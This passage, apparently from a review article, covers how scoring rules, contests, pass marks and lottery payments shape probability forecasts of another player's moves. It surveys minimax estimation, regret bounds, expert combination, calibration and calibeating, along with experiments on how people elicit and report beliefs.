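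In games, the linked payment often comes from the player's own move. In *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010), Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether players use their forecasts to insure their moves. Their first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first mover defects, both earn 10. If the first mover cooperates, the second can also cooperate, and both earn 14, or defect, and the first earns 7 and the second 17. Each of the 60 participants also guessed how many of nine others would cooperate as second mover, and was paid based on the squared error of the guess. A cautious first mover could cooperate and then insure against defection by stating a pessimistic guess.

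Half the participants earned money for both the game and the guess. For the other half, a random draw decided which of the two would count, at double the exchange rate. The draw prevents hedging because the player never receives both payments, so one can't make up for the other. The two groups behaved almost identically. With both payments, 16 of 30 people cooperated as first mover, and their average guess was 6.13. With the random draw, 17 of 30 cooperated, and their average guess was 6.18.

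In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, an earlier version of the study, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) also tried presenting the decision as an investment. Of the 25 people who chose the risky investment, only two made the slightly pessimistic guess that would have insured it, while four made a slightly optimistic one. The researchers concluded at the time that hedging was not a serious concern.

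The 2010 article added a game in which hedging was much easier to see. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose the same letter, both earn nothing. If they differ, the player who chose X earns 16 and the player who chose Y earns 14. Each player also guesses the other's choice, and a guess made with full confidence earns 15 if it is right and nothing otherwise. A player who chooses X and guesses Y therefore earns 31 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a player who chooses X and guesses X earns 15 if the guess is right and 16 if it is wrong.

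When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 people made a fully confident guess that insured their move. When a random draw chose which one task paid, 12 of 74 did. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but people's later explanations make it more convincing. In the first group, 15 people described the opportunity to hedge, including 11 of the 13 who appeared to use it. Only two people in the second group mentioned it. A few in the second group still insured their moves to be right in exactly one task and have a known 50% chance of being paid. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity aversion.

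Some people who saw the opportunity to hedge expected their counterparts to hedge too, and chose the best reply to that. The payment scheme had therefore changed the behaviour being forecast, even among players who did not hedge. In another version, which offered an obviously safe guess, many people chose that guess and hedging almost disappeared, although combining a move with an opposing guess would have paid better. A report of 0.5 is a similarly obvious safe option.

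### Contests

In a winner-take-all contest, players care about their rank rather than their score. Suppose two players are about to start the last round, and both believe that A has a probability of 0.75. The player with the lower total loss wins the prize.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3, reporting 0.5 guarantees the prize, because the leader loses only 0.25 in the round and the rival can't lose less than zero. If the leader honestly reported 0.75 and B happened, the leader would lose 0.5625, and a rival who had reported 0.5 would overtake. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.75 worsens the leader's expected score by 0.0625, but the score now matters only for winning the prize.

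If the leader is ahead by only 0.05 and reports 0.75, a trailing player who also reports 0.75 is certain to finish behind, because both incur the same loss. If the trailing player reports 0.9 instead and A happens, their loss is 0.01 and the leader's is 0.0625, which is just enough of a difference for the trailing player to win. Exaggerating therefore raises their chance of the prize from zero to 75%.

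These two patterns depend on the size of the lead. A leader who is only slightly ahead and can foresee the rival's report of 0.9 does better by copying it than by moderating. If the lead is 0.1, the trailing player can't catch an honest leader by exaggerating, because the leader would lose only 0.0625 if A happened. The trailing player has to report less than about 0.68 and hope for B.

With many entrants, someone's bold forecasts will probably turn out well, so a cautious player has little chance of coming first. In the World Cup contest, the safe report finished far from the top.

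### Pass marks

An evaluator might instead reward every player whose average loss is at most 0.25, the score of someone who knows nothing about the counterpart. Reporting 0.5 in every round guarantees the reward. In a single round, any report above 0.5 passes only if the counterpart chooses A, so 0.5 is the best report for anyone who isn't completely sure.

Honest reporting becomes less risky over more rounds, but mainly for players whose opponents are predictable. Over ten rounds, a player who correctly reports 0.9 in every round passes about 99% of the time. One who correctly reports 0.6 passes only 63% of the time, despite knowing more than someone who always reports 0.5.

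Requiring an average strictly below 0.25 does little to discourage hedging. The player can report 0.5 in every round except the one they feel surest about, and they will pass if that prediction is right.

A stricter mark makes permanent hedging useless, but players can still hedge once they have a good score. Suppose the mark is an average loss of 0.2 over ten rounds, which allows a total loss of 2. A player who reports 0.9 in the first three rounds and is right each time has lost 0.03. The player can then report 0.5 in the other seven rounds and be certain to pass, because the total will be 1.78 whatever the outcomes are.

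### Paying in lottery tickets

One remedy for risk aversion is to let the score determine the player's chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, the player wins the prize with probability 1 − (q − y)² and otherwise gets nothing. The scorer can do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 after the counterpart has chosen, and awarding the prize if the player's Brier loss is no greater than that number.

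With only two possible payments, the shape of the utility function no longer affects which report is best. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest overall chance of winning it. That chance is 1 minus the expected Brier loss, so an honest report is best. For Liu and Saona's analyst, an honest report now gives an 81.25% chance of the prize, while a report of 0.5, which no longer guarantees a payment, gives a 75% chance.

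The corrected payment described above is the cash that a player with a given θ would accept in place of this lottery ticket. Liu and Saona point out the same relationship for the rules they find optimal. The scorer has to know θ to work out what a ticket is worth to the player in cash, but can pay with actual tickets without knowing it.

Even with the lottery, a player who has only a range for p and minimises the worst expected loss will report the point in that range nearest 0.5. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that people's reports under this rule also lean towards the centre.

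Armantier and Treich add that the remedy works in theory only if every payment linked to the event is in tickets, including bonuses and winnings from bets. With a cash bonus, the lottery can distort the report more than ordinary payment does. Suppose the player with θ = 3.47 believes A has a probability of 0.75 and gets a cash bonus of 1 if A happens, and the lottery prize is also worth 1. Winning the prize on top of the bonus is worth only 1/32 as much to this player as winning it without the bonus, so the player cares mostly about winning if B happens. The player's best report is about 0.09, compared with 0.29 when the forecast itself pays cash.

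Pass marks and winner-take-all contests also offer a single prize, but there the chance of winning jumps when the player's loss crosses a threshold. In the lottery, the chance instead falls steadily as the loss rises. A two-player contest can work the same way if each player's chance of the prize is one half plus half the difference between the rival's average loss and their own. Honest reports are then best for both players, whoever is ahead.

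The disadvantage is that the better forecaster wins less often. If the counterpart chooses A with probability 0.9, a player who reports 0.9 would beat one who always reports 0.5 only 58% of the time. In an ordinary ten-round contest, the same player would win outright about 93% of the time.

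## Repeated play and learning about the counterpart

Over many rounds, a player can learn from the counterpart's earlier choices. Whether a cautious player does so depends on which quantity they want to keep small in the worst case.

Suppose the counterpart chooses A with the same unknown probability p in every round, and the player has watched n rounds. The player needs a plan that gives a report q for each possible record of those rounds. For a given p, the plan's expected loss in the next round is p(1 − p) plus the average of (q − p)² over the possible records.

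If p = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 plus the average of (q − 0.5)². Every record of n choices then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so a plan that departs from 0.5 after even one record has an expected loss above 0.25. Always reporting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 for every p, so it is the only plan that minimises the worst-case expected loss. A player who follows it never learns anything, which was Myrvold's objection.

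The minimax player gives up a lot for very little protection. Consider a plan that reports 0.9 if all 100 past choices were A and 0.5 otherwise. If p is 0.99, this plan has an expected loss about 0.085 lower than always reporting 0.5. The minimax player still rejects it because it does slightly worse in the worst case, where p is about 0.69 and the expected loss rises by less than a billionth of a billionth.

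The same problem arises in the theory of choosing between an existing policy and a new one. Economists call the rule of maximising the worst-case benefit *maximin*. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), maximin typically leads to "no-data rules", which keep the existing policy whatever the evidence. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes the same point about data from randomised trials and notes that Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. Minimising the worst regret works much better with such data, and in common trial designs it comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

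### Estimating p

In the prediction game, the regret against someone who knows p is (q − p)², so a player who minimises the worst expected regret is looking for the best worst-case estimate of p. Suppose the counterpart chose A in x of the n rounds. The player could add a imaginary choices of A and a imaginary choices of B to the record, and report the resulting frequency, (x + a)/(n + 2a). The expected squared error of this estimate is

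[a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)².

If a = 0, the player reports the raw frequency, and the error is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5. If a is large, the error is largest when p is 0 or 1. If a = √n/2, the term containing p disappears and the error is the same for every p. The report is then

(x + √n/2) / (n + √n),

and its expected squared error is 1/(4(√n + 1)²).

This is the minimax estimate, though equal errors alone don't prove it, as with the report of 0.5 in a single round. Lecture notes from Duke University complete the proof by showing that the estimate is also the best reply to a particular prior. That prior is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves that describe beliefs about an unknown probability. Under it, no other plan has a lower average error, so none can have a lower error at every p. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*,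 found minimax estimates for several such problems, and *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), an account of Lehmann's work, credits them with this derivation.

In *An elementary approach for minimax estimation of Bernoulli proportion*, Sheen and Mei (2020) write the minimax estimate after n rounds as a weighted average of the raw frequency and 0.5, with weight 1/(√n + 1) on 0.5. After one round that weight is 1/2, so the player reports 0.75 after an A and 0.25 after a B. The weight falls to 1/3 after four rounds and 1/11 after 100.

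Laplace's rule, (x + 1)/(n + 2), adds one imaginary choice of each kind however long the record is. It is the best report for someone who initially considers every value of p equally likely. With four rounds, √n/2 is 1, so Laplace's rule gives the minimax estimate.

| Record | Raw frequency | Laplace's rule | Minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
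| 75 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.955 |

The minimax estimate improves most on the raw frequency when p is near 0.5, where the raw frequency is least reliable. With four rounds, the minimax estimate's expected squared error is 0.028 for every p. The raw frequency's error is 0.0625 at p = 0.5, but it drops below 0.028 when p is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87. With 100 rounds, the minimax error is 0.0021, and the raw frequency does better when p is below 0.29 or above 0.71. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* uses this comparison to illustrate that usually no estimator is best for every p. With a long record, a player who expects most counterparts to have strong habits would therefore do better with the raw frequency or Laplace's rule.

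Learning can also do worse than reporting 0.5. A report of 0.5 has a regret of (p − 0.5)², so the minimax estimate beats it only if p is more than 1/(2(√n + 1)) away from 0.5. This means p must be below 0.33 or above 0.67 after four rounds, and below 0.455 or above 0.545 after 100.

The pull towards 0.5 is much weaker under logarithmic loss. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout (2012), in *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin*, report that among rules that add imaginary choices to the record, the one with the best worst case adds about half a choice of each kind, even in long records. For 75 As in 100 rounds, the resulting estimate is about 0.748. Logarithmic loss penalises a given error more when p is near 0 or 1, so a player gains little by sacrificing accuracy there to improve it near 0.5.

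Ferrie and Blume-Kohout mainly study records that contain mistakes. If a player misreads 10% of the counterpart's choices, a counterpart who never chooses A will seem to choose it 10% of the time. If the record shows 8% As, the obvious correction gives a probability of −2.5%. They find that the worst-case regret under logarithmic loss after n choices shrinks only as 1/√n with such records, compared with 1/n for accurate ones.

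The player may also know something about p before the first round, such as an upper limit. Sheen and Mei solve this case for a single observation. If the limit is 0.2, the player reports 0.2 after an A and about 0.094 after a B. A player who minimised the worst expected loss would report 0.2 either way.

### Regret in hindsight

A real counterpart may change strategy or react to the player, so there may be no fixed p to estimate. The player can still compare their total loss with that of the best constant report in hindsight. If the counterpart chose A in x of T rounds, the best constant report is x/T, and its total loss is x(T − x)/T. Regret is now the player's total loss minus this amount.

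With two rounds, the best constant report loses nothing if both choices are the same, and 0.5 in total if they differ. Suppose the player reports 0.5 in the first round and the counterpart chooses A. The player has lost 0.25 and must choose a second report, q. The final regret will be

- 0.25 + (1 − q)² if the counterpart chooses A again;
- 0.25 + q² − 0.5 if the counterpart chooses B.

Raising q lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Both equal 0.3125 at q = 0.75. After a B, the player reports 0.25 for the same reason.

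For any first report r, the best second report is still 0.75 after an A, with a regret of (1 − r)² + 1/16, or 0.25 after a B, with a regret of r² + 1/16. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at r = 0.5, so 0.5 is the best first report. A player who reported 0.5 in both rounds would have a regret of 0.5 if the counterpart made the same choice twice.

Koolen, Malek and Bartlett (2014), in *Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games*, solve the game for any number of rounds. After n rounds with x As, the player reports

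1/2 + αₙ₊₁(x − n/2),

so the report moves away from 0.5 in proportion to how far the number of As is from half. The multipliers come from working backwards from the last round, where α is 1/T. Each earlier multiplier is the next one plus its square. With two rounds, α₂ = 1/2 and α₁ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the formula gives the reports of 0.5 and 0.75 found above.

The player has to know how many rounds there will be, and a longer game calls for a more cautious start. After one A, the player reports 0.75 in a two-round game, 0.72 in a three-round game and 0.66 in a ten-round game. After nine As in a ten-round game, the player reports 0.95 for the last round. In the last round, the formula always amounts to adding half an imaginary choice of each kind to the observed counts.

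The worst regret is a quarter of the sum of the multipliers, which Koolen and colleagues prove is at most (1 + ln T)/4.

| Rounds | Lowest possible worst regret | Worst regret from always reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| 100 | at most 1.40 | 25 |
| 1,000 | at most 1.98 | 250 |

These totals hold even if the counterpart is hostile and knows the strategy. They also limit the player's actual loss, because 0.5 is one of the constant reports in the comparison. Over 1,000 rounds, the player loses at most 250 + 1.98, an average of about 0.252 per round. This guarantee is better than the average of 0.256 under McCracken and Bowling's shrinking allowance, but their player can use any model of the opponent, while this one uses only the count of As.

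A cautious player has little reason to report 0.5 in every round of a long game. This minimax strategy improves the guarantee by 0.002 per round but gives up everything the player could learn from the counterpart's overall frequency. The case for learning is weaker in a game of two or three rounds, because the possible extra loss is larger relative to the total.

A player with low regret can still predict poorly. If the counterpart alternates between A and B, the best constant report is 0.5, so the player may lose about 0.25 per round, while someone who noticed the pattern would lose nothing. The comparison also treats the counterpart's choices as fixed, but a counterpart who reacts to reports might have chosen differently if the player had made the same report every time.

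### Combining experts

The player can benefit from patterns by using a richer set of benchmarks, called "experts". An expert is any source that gives a probability before each round. One might always give 0.5, another might predict that the counterpart will repeat the last choice, and a third might be a detailed model of the counterpart.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2018), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, give a method for combining K experts. Every expert starts with the same weight. After each round, the player multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−2 × loss), where the loss is that expert's one-sided Brier loss, so experts who predict badly lose influence quickly. To choose a report, the player calculates how much weight would survive if the counterpart chose A and how much would survive if the counterpart chose B. The report is

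1/2 + (1/4) ln(weight surviving A / weight surviving B).

With one expert, this formula gives that expert's own report.

Suppose a player can't decide between the minimax report of 0.5 and a model that always gives A a probability of 0.9. Treating them as two experts gives the following reports:

| Choices so far | Share of weight on the model | Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A | 0.62 | 0.72 |
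| B | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| A ten times | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Vovk and Zhdanov prove that the player's total loss is never more than (ln K)/2 above that of the best of K experts, and that no method can guarantee a smaller gap. (Their figure is ln K because they use the two-sided score.) With two experts, the gap is at most about 0.35 over a match of any length. A player who can accept finishing up to 0.35 behind someone who always reports 0.5 can also stay within 0.35 of the model's loss if the model turns out to be right.

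Adding experts only slightly raises the limit on how far the player's total loss can exceed the best expert's. With ten experts, that limit is 1.15. If one of them correctly predicts that the counterpart will alternate, the player loses at most 1.15 over the whole match, while the best constant report would lose 25 over 100 rounds.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on 10,087 tennis matches, using the betting odds of four bookmakers as the experts' forecasts, and on 6,473 English football matches, using eight bookmakers. In both cases the method's total loss stayed close to that of whichever bookmaker was doing best at the time, even though some bookmakers did poorly. For tennis, the maximum gap allowed by the theory was small and not much larger than the actual gap. The method is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best expert, so it can't help if every expert is bad.

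### Forecast hedging

A player might instead aim for calibration. The counterpart chooses A in about 70% of the rounds in which a calibrated player reports 0.7, and the frequency of A similarly matches every other probability the player reports often.

Always reporting 0.5 does not achieve this. If the counterpart always chooses A, every report is off by 0.5. The constant report is calibrated only if the counterpart chooses A about half the time.

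Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a player can guarantee calibration whatever the counterpart does. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2023), the result was so surprising that several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that it could not be true, and publication took seven years.

Hart's own proof uses the minimax theorem, with calibration error as the payoff instead of Brier loss. A player who knew the counterpart's strategy could work out the probability of A in each round and report it, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. If the game is finite and both sides can randomise, the theorem implies that the player has a strategy that guarantees the same result without this knowledge, although the proof doesn't show how to find it. Hart shows that N³ rounds are enough for an expected average error of at most 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes at most 1,000 rounds.

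Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple procedure for keeping forecasts calibrated. The player reports only probabilities on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each of these, the player keeps a running gap, which is the number of times A followed that report minus the number expected if the report were accurate. If the player has reported 0.6 ten times and A followed eight times, the gap is 8 − 6 = 2. A positive gap means the report has been too low, and a negative gap means too high.

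If some report has a gap of zero, the player uses it. Otherwise, the player finds two neighbouring reports, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap for a report of 0 can't be negative and the gap for a report of 1 can't be positive. The player then chooses between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

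Suppose the gap is 2 for 0.6 and −1 for 0.7, and no report has a gap of zero. The player reports 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. If the counterpart chooses A, reporting 0.6 widens its gap, while reporting 0.7 narrows its gap. If the counterpart chooses B, the reverse is true. On average the two effects nearly cancel, and the small remainder depends on the distance between the two reports. The gaps therefore grow much more slowly than the number of rounds. A slight variant of the procedure reduces the long-run error to half the grid spacing, or 0.05 on this grid.

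Foster and Hart borrow the word "hedging" from finance, because new errors offset old ones. They do not mean reporting a probability nearer 0.5 than one's belief, and the reports can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Against a counterpart who always chooses A, the player tries each report below 1 at most once and then reports 1 for the rest of the game. The procedure requires no belief about the counterpart. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, since the player only repairs a past record.

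The randomness is necessary because a counterpart who could predict the exact report could choose A whenever it was below 0.5 and B otherwise, making every report wrong by at least 0.5. But this strategy works only because the definition of calibration treats reports of 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated. Foster and Hart also define *continuous calibration*, which pools nearby reports. If a player alternated between 0.499 and 0.501 against this counterpart, A would occur in half of the pooled rounds, matching the average report of 0.5. Players can guarantee continuous calibration without randomising, even if the counterpart sees every report before choosing.

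### Calibeating

A strategy that guarantees calibration can still get a poor Brier score. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but has an average Brier loss of 0.25, while one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days has a loss of zero.

The average Brier loss is the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each report and how often the event followed that report. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among rounds with the same report. Suppose a forecaster knows which days will be rainy but hedges, saying 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry days. The calibration score is 0.0625, and the refinement score is zero because each report always precedes the same weather.

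A second player can correct the hedging without understanding the weather. After each report, the second player looks up the earlier rounds with the same report and states how often it rained in them. After each report has appeared once, the second player says 100% whenever the forecaster says 75%, and 0% whenever the forecaster says 25%, and has no further loss. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*, which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration score. They prove that the method achieves this in the long run for any forecaster and any sequence of events, even if the frequencies never converge.

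Having to learn the frequencies adds little to the second player's loss. For each distinct report the forecaster uses, the second player's total loss exceeds that of the best correction in hindsight by at most 1 + ln m, where m is the number of times that report has appeared. This bound is four times the one for Koolen and colleagues' strategy, but the second player doesn't need to know when the game will end.

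Calibeating can't recover information that the reports don't contain. If the forecaster knows that rainy and dry days alternate but says 50% every day, the second player can only report the overall frequency of rain, which is also about 50%. If the forecaster hedges only partway to 50%, the reports still differ between rainy and dry days, and the second player can use that difference.

A player can apply the same correction to their own intended reports. The corrected reports may still be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomised procedure that is calibrated and calibeats the original forecaster.

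*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a player who is calibrated by the quadratic measure is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. However, a player who calibeats a forecaster under the quadratic rule may fail to do so under another bounded rule, as one of the paper's examples shows. The simple correction by past frequencies works for every proper rule whose losses change smoothly enough with the report.

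They also explain why calibration is useful to someone who acts on the reports. A person who always chooses the best action for a calibrated report has no long-run regret, whatever their bounded payoffs, meaning that no consistent reinterpretation of the reports would have done better.

### Defensive forecasting

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed a closely related approach in 2005. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey the methods that grew out of it. The player decides which errors matter and keeps a running total of them. In each round, the player chooses a report so that neither of the counterpart's choices would push the total much further in the direction it already leans.

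In Perdomo and Recht's simplest example, the player only wants the average report to match the overall frequency of A. Each round, the player subtracts the sum of the reports so far from the number of As so far, then reports 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The first report is 0, and each later report copies the counterpart's previous choice, with 1 standing for A. After T rounds, the average report differs from the frequency of A by at most 1/T.

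This strategy can do very badly under the Brier loss. If the counterpart alternates, starting with A, the player reports 0, 1, 0, 1 and loses 1 in every round. The average report still matches the frequency almost perfectly, which was the player's goal, but that goal is a poor one for this game.

The player gets low regret under the Brier loss by keeping running totals of both the plain errors and the errors weighted by a quantity that depends on the report. The weighted totals show whether reports in particular ranges have been too high or too low. Before each round, the player combines the totals into a function of the next report. If the function is zero for some report, the player uses that report, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the range. If the function is positive for every report, the player reports 1, and if it is negative for every report, the player reports 0.

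Perdomo and Recht's general argument gives a regret of at most 2√(2T) against the best constant report in hindsight. That is about 89 over 1,000 rounds, compared with less than 2 for Koolen and colleagues' strategy. Perdomo and Recht sought short proofs that cover many problems rather than the tightest bound on each. The advantage of their approach is that a player can add information about each round to the totals, such as the previous moves, and compete with the best linear formula based on that information. The player can also combine the totals for low regret with those for calibration and pursue both goals at once.

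Perdomo and Recht stress that none of these guarantees shows that the player can predict the future. The guarantees hold even if the counterpart's past and future choices are unrelated. The quality of the reports depends on the quality of the benchmark, which the player can't know in advance. If no constant report or formula predicts the counterpart well, a player with almost no regret will still score poorly.

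## How people and language models forecast in such games

In experiments, people often give probabilities too far from 0.5 when they forecast another person's choices, and too close to 0.5 when the experimenter has told them the true probability. In several experiments with language models, the models choose an action instead of giving a probability. In one of these experiments, the models' written reasoning shows that some guard against the worst case and others try to predict the opponent.

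### Forecasting other people's moves

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, had 48 Princeton students forecast moves from an earlier experiment by the economists Nyarko and Schotter. In that experiment, pairs of New York University students repeatedly played a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column player: Green | Column player: Red |
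|---|---|---|
| Row player: Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Row player: Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The row player wants the colours to match. At the equilibrium, each player chooses Green 40% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter had also paid the players, under a quadratic scoring rule, to forecast each other's moves, so Palfrey and Wang could compare the players' forecasts with those of people who only watched.

The Princeton students first played ten rounds themselves and then watched seven of the original pairs. For each pair, they saw the first five rounds, forecast one player's move in round 6, learned what that player had done, and continued in the same way to round 10. This made 35 forecasts per student. There were three groups of 16 students, each with its own payment rule:

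- The linear rule paid one dollar times the probability the student had given to the actual move.
- The quadratic rule paid one dollar minus the Brier loss.
- The logarithmic rule paid one dollar plus 0.45 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual move.

Only the quadratic and logarithmic rules are proper. Logarithmic payments have no lower limit, so all three groups had to keep their forecasts between 10% and 90%. Students could revise each forecast after seeing three others' forecasts. The revisions brought the forecasts closer together but barely improved them. The figures below are for the first forecasts.

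| Forecasters | Forecasts of at most 10% or at least 90% | Average distance from 50%, in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, linear rule | 33% | 19.4 | −0.17 |
| Observers, quadratic rule | 20% | 16.4 | 0.30 |
| Observers, logarithmic rule | 2.5% | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| Original players, quadratic rule | 26% | 24.0 | 0.03 |

The slope is how many points the actual frequency of Green rose for each point the forecast rose. A perfectly calibrated group would have a slope of 1.

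As theory predicts, the linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, but these did not help predict the outcome. Green came up 53% of the time when students in that group gave it a probability of 10%, and 37% of the time when they gave it 90%.

Under the proper rules, Green came up more often when students thought it more likely, but their forecasts were too extreme. The fitted lines for these two groups pass almost exactly through 50%, so the earlier break-even rule applies. Moving a forecast away from 50% lowers the average Brier loss only if the actual frequency moves at least half as far, and in these groups it moved about 0.3 times as far. The published figures imply that the quadratic group lost about 0.02 more per forecast than it would have by always answering 50%.

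Most of that extra loss came from the group's 110 forecasts at the limits. Green came up 36% of the time after a forecast of 10%, and only 51% of the time after a forecast of 90%. The average Brier loss on these forecasts was about 0.33.

Forecasters had little to discover in this game, however. Row players chose Green 43% of the time and column players 56%. Someone who knew these two frequencies, but nothing about individual players, would have beaten someone who always forecast 50% by at most 0.005 per forecast. People might do better against more predictable opponents.

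In all three groups, about 30% of forecasts were exactly 50%. Some students may have chosen 50% to hedge, but it was also a sensible belief.

Palfrey and Wang couldn't explain why the logarithmic rule produced more moderate forecasts than the quadratic one. In a standard model of risk aversion, the two rules distort forecasts almost equally. A student who gave 90% to the wrong colour lost about 4 cents under the logarithmic rule but still earned 19 cents under the quadratic rule. A dislike of losing money might therefore explain why students avoided the limits, but not why their other forecasts were also closer to 50%.

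Among the forecasters scored with a proper rule, the original players did worst. Their forecasts were almost unrelated to what their opponents did, and on average leaned the wrong way: they expected row players to choose Green 53% of the time and column players 44%. They were also earning money from the game, which could have distorted their forecasts.

However, when Palfrey and Wang let another group of observers use the whole range from 0 to 100%, those observers were about as bold as the players. The average distance from 50% rose to 23.8 points, compared with the players' 24.0. These observers were still better calibrated than the players, but they came from a different university and had somewhat different instructions, so the players' stake in the game may not be the only reason for the difference in calibration.

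### Reporting a known probability

A person who forecasts badly may hold an inaccurate belief or may be misreporting an accurate one. Danz and colleagues separated the two by telling people the probability. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then stated how likely it was that the computer had selected the red urn, so they only had to repeat the number.

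The binarized rule, under which a better score means a better chance of a fixed prize, determined whether they won $8. Everyone learned that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The treatments, with about 60 students each, differed in what else the students saw:

| Information about the incentives | Wrong reports when the chance was 50% | Wrong reports when it was not 50% | Wrong reports towards 50%, when it was not 50% |
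|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each possible report | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| A verbal description of how the prize draw worked | 20% | 28% | 11% |
| No details | 24% | 20% | 6% |

Full information about the incentives made honest reporting less common. With it, 85% of students misreported at least once in ten rounds, and the average wrong report missed by about 17 points. Without any details about the incentives, half the students reported correctly every time.

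In a further treatment, students saw their chances of winning only after each round. The share of wrong reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Danz and colleagues treat this rise as more evidence of a pull towards the centre, but when the true chance was not 50%, 28% of the late reports erred towards the nearer extreme and only 9% towards 50%. The treatment is therefore better evidence that information about incentives causes errors than that it pulls reports towards the centre.

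### Why risk aversion is not the explanation

The prize is fixed, so a student who maximises expected utility has no reason to hedge out of risk aversion. Danz and colleagues also measured the students' attitudes to risk, which did not predict how often a student misreported or whether the reports leaned towards 50%.

A better explanation starts with what the students saw on the screen. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. Reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. This looks like a good trade to someone who doesn't weigh the two cases by their probabilities. It is a small mistake, because it reduces the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%.

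The calculator did this weighing for the students. With it, errors no longer tended to fall on the side nearer 50%, but 40% of reports were still wrong when the true chance was not 50%. The researchers also made a rough estimate of what caused the errors under full information, again for true chances other than 50%. About a quarter came from failing to combine the two cases, 38% would have happened even if students had seen no details of the incentives, and the remaining 37% came from some other feature of the incentives.

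Some students may have wanted similar chances of winning in both cases. One explained, "I kept my initial answers at 50% because you get a 75% chance". Answering 50% is the minimax strategy, which the student had found from the numbers on the screen.

Danz and colleagues tested this preference directly by removing the question about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose a pair of winning chances, given a 20% or 30% chance that the red case would apply. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the chance of red was 20%, 51% of people chose a pair that corresponded to a report nearer the centre, and 20% erred towards the nearer extreme. The incentives themselves therefore lead people to choose balanced options, even when nobody asks for a probability.

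Giving participants details of the incentives also increased errors under an ordinary quadratic payment, from 26% to 39%. Risk aversion could contribute to these errors, but measured risk attitudes again did not predict who misreported.

Students in the prediction game have to work out a probability for themselves, which the main experiment didn't require. Later questions did require it, because students saw balls drawn from the selected urn and had to update their reports. Students still sometimes chose the safe report of exactly 50% when the correct probability was intermediate. They did so in 12% of these cases when they had full information, compared with 3% when they had no details.

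This kind of hedging can hide real differences between people. In another experiment by Danz and colleagues, participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four on an adding task. When participants weren't given details of the incentives, men's estimates were 15 points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were given the details, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

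### Replication and unpaid forecasts

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the lean towards the centre. A reanalysis can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a test with new participants, who were to forecast lottery draws with known odds. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference, but only eight took part.

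If payment rules cause errors, an experimenter might get more accurate answers by asking for a probability without paying for accuracy. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared unpaid answers with two paid methods, the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. In the second, a random draw decides whether the prize depends on the event or on a lottery with known odds, and the stated probability sets the cutoff between them.

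Both paid methods took people longer and produced larger errors than simply asking. Errors were larger and more systematic under the binarized rule than under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method. People who reasoned well about probabilities made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule. According to a research-centre summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found BDM difficult often tried harder, which improved their accuracy. Extra effort did not improve accuracy under the binarized rule.

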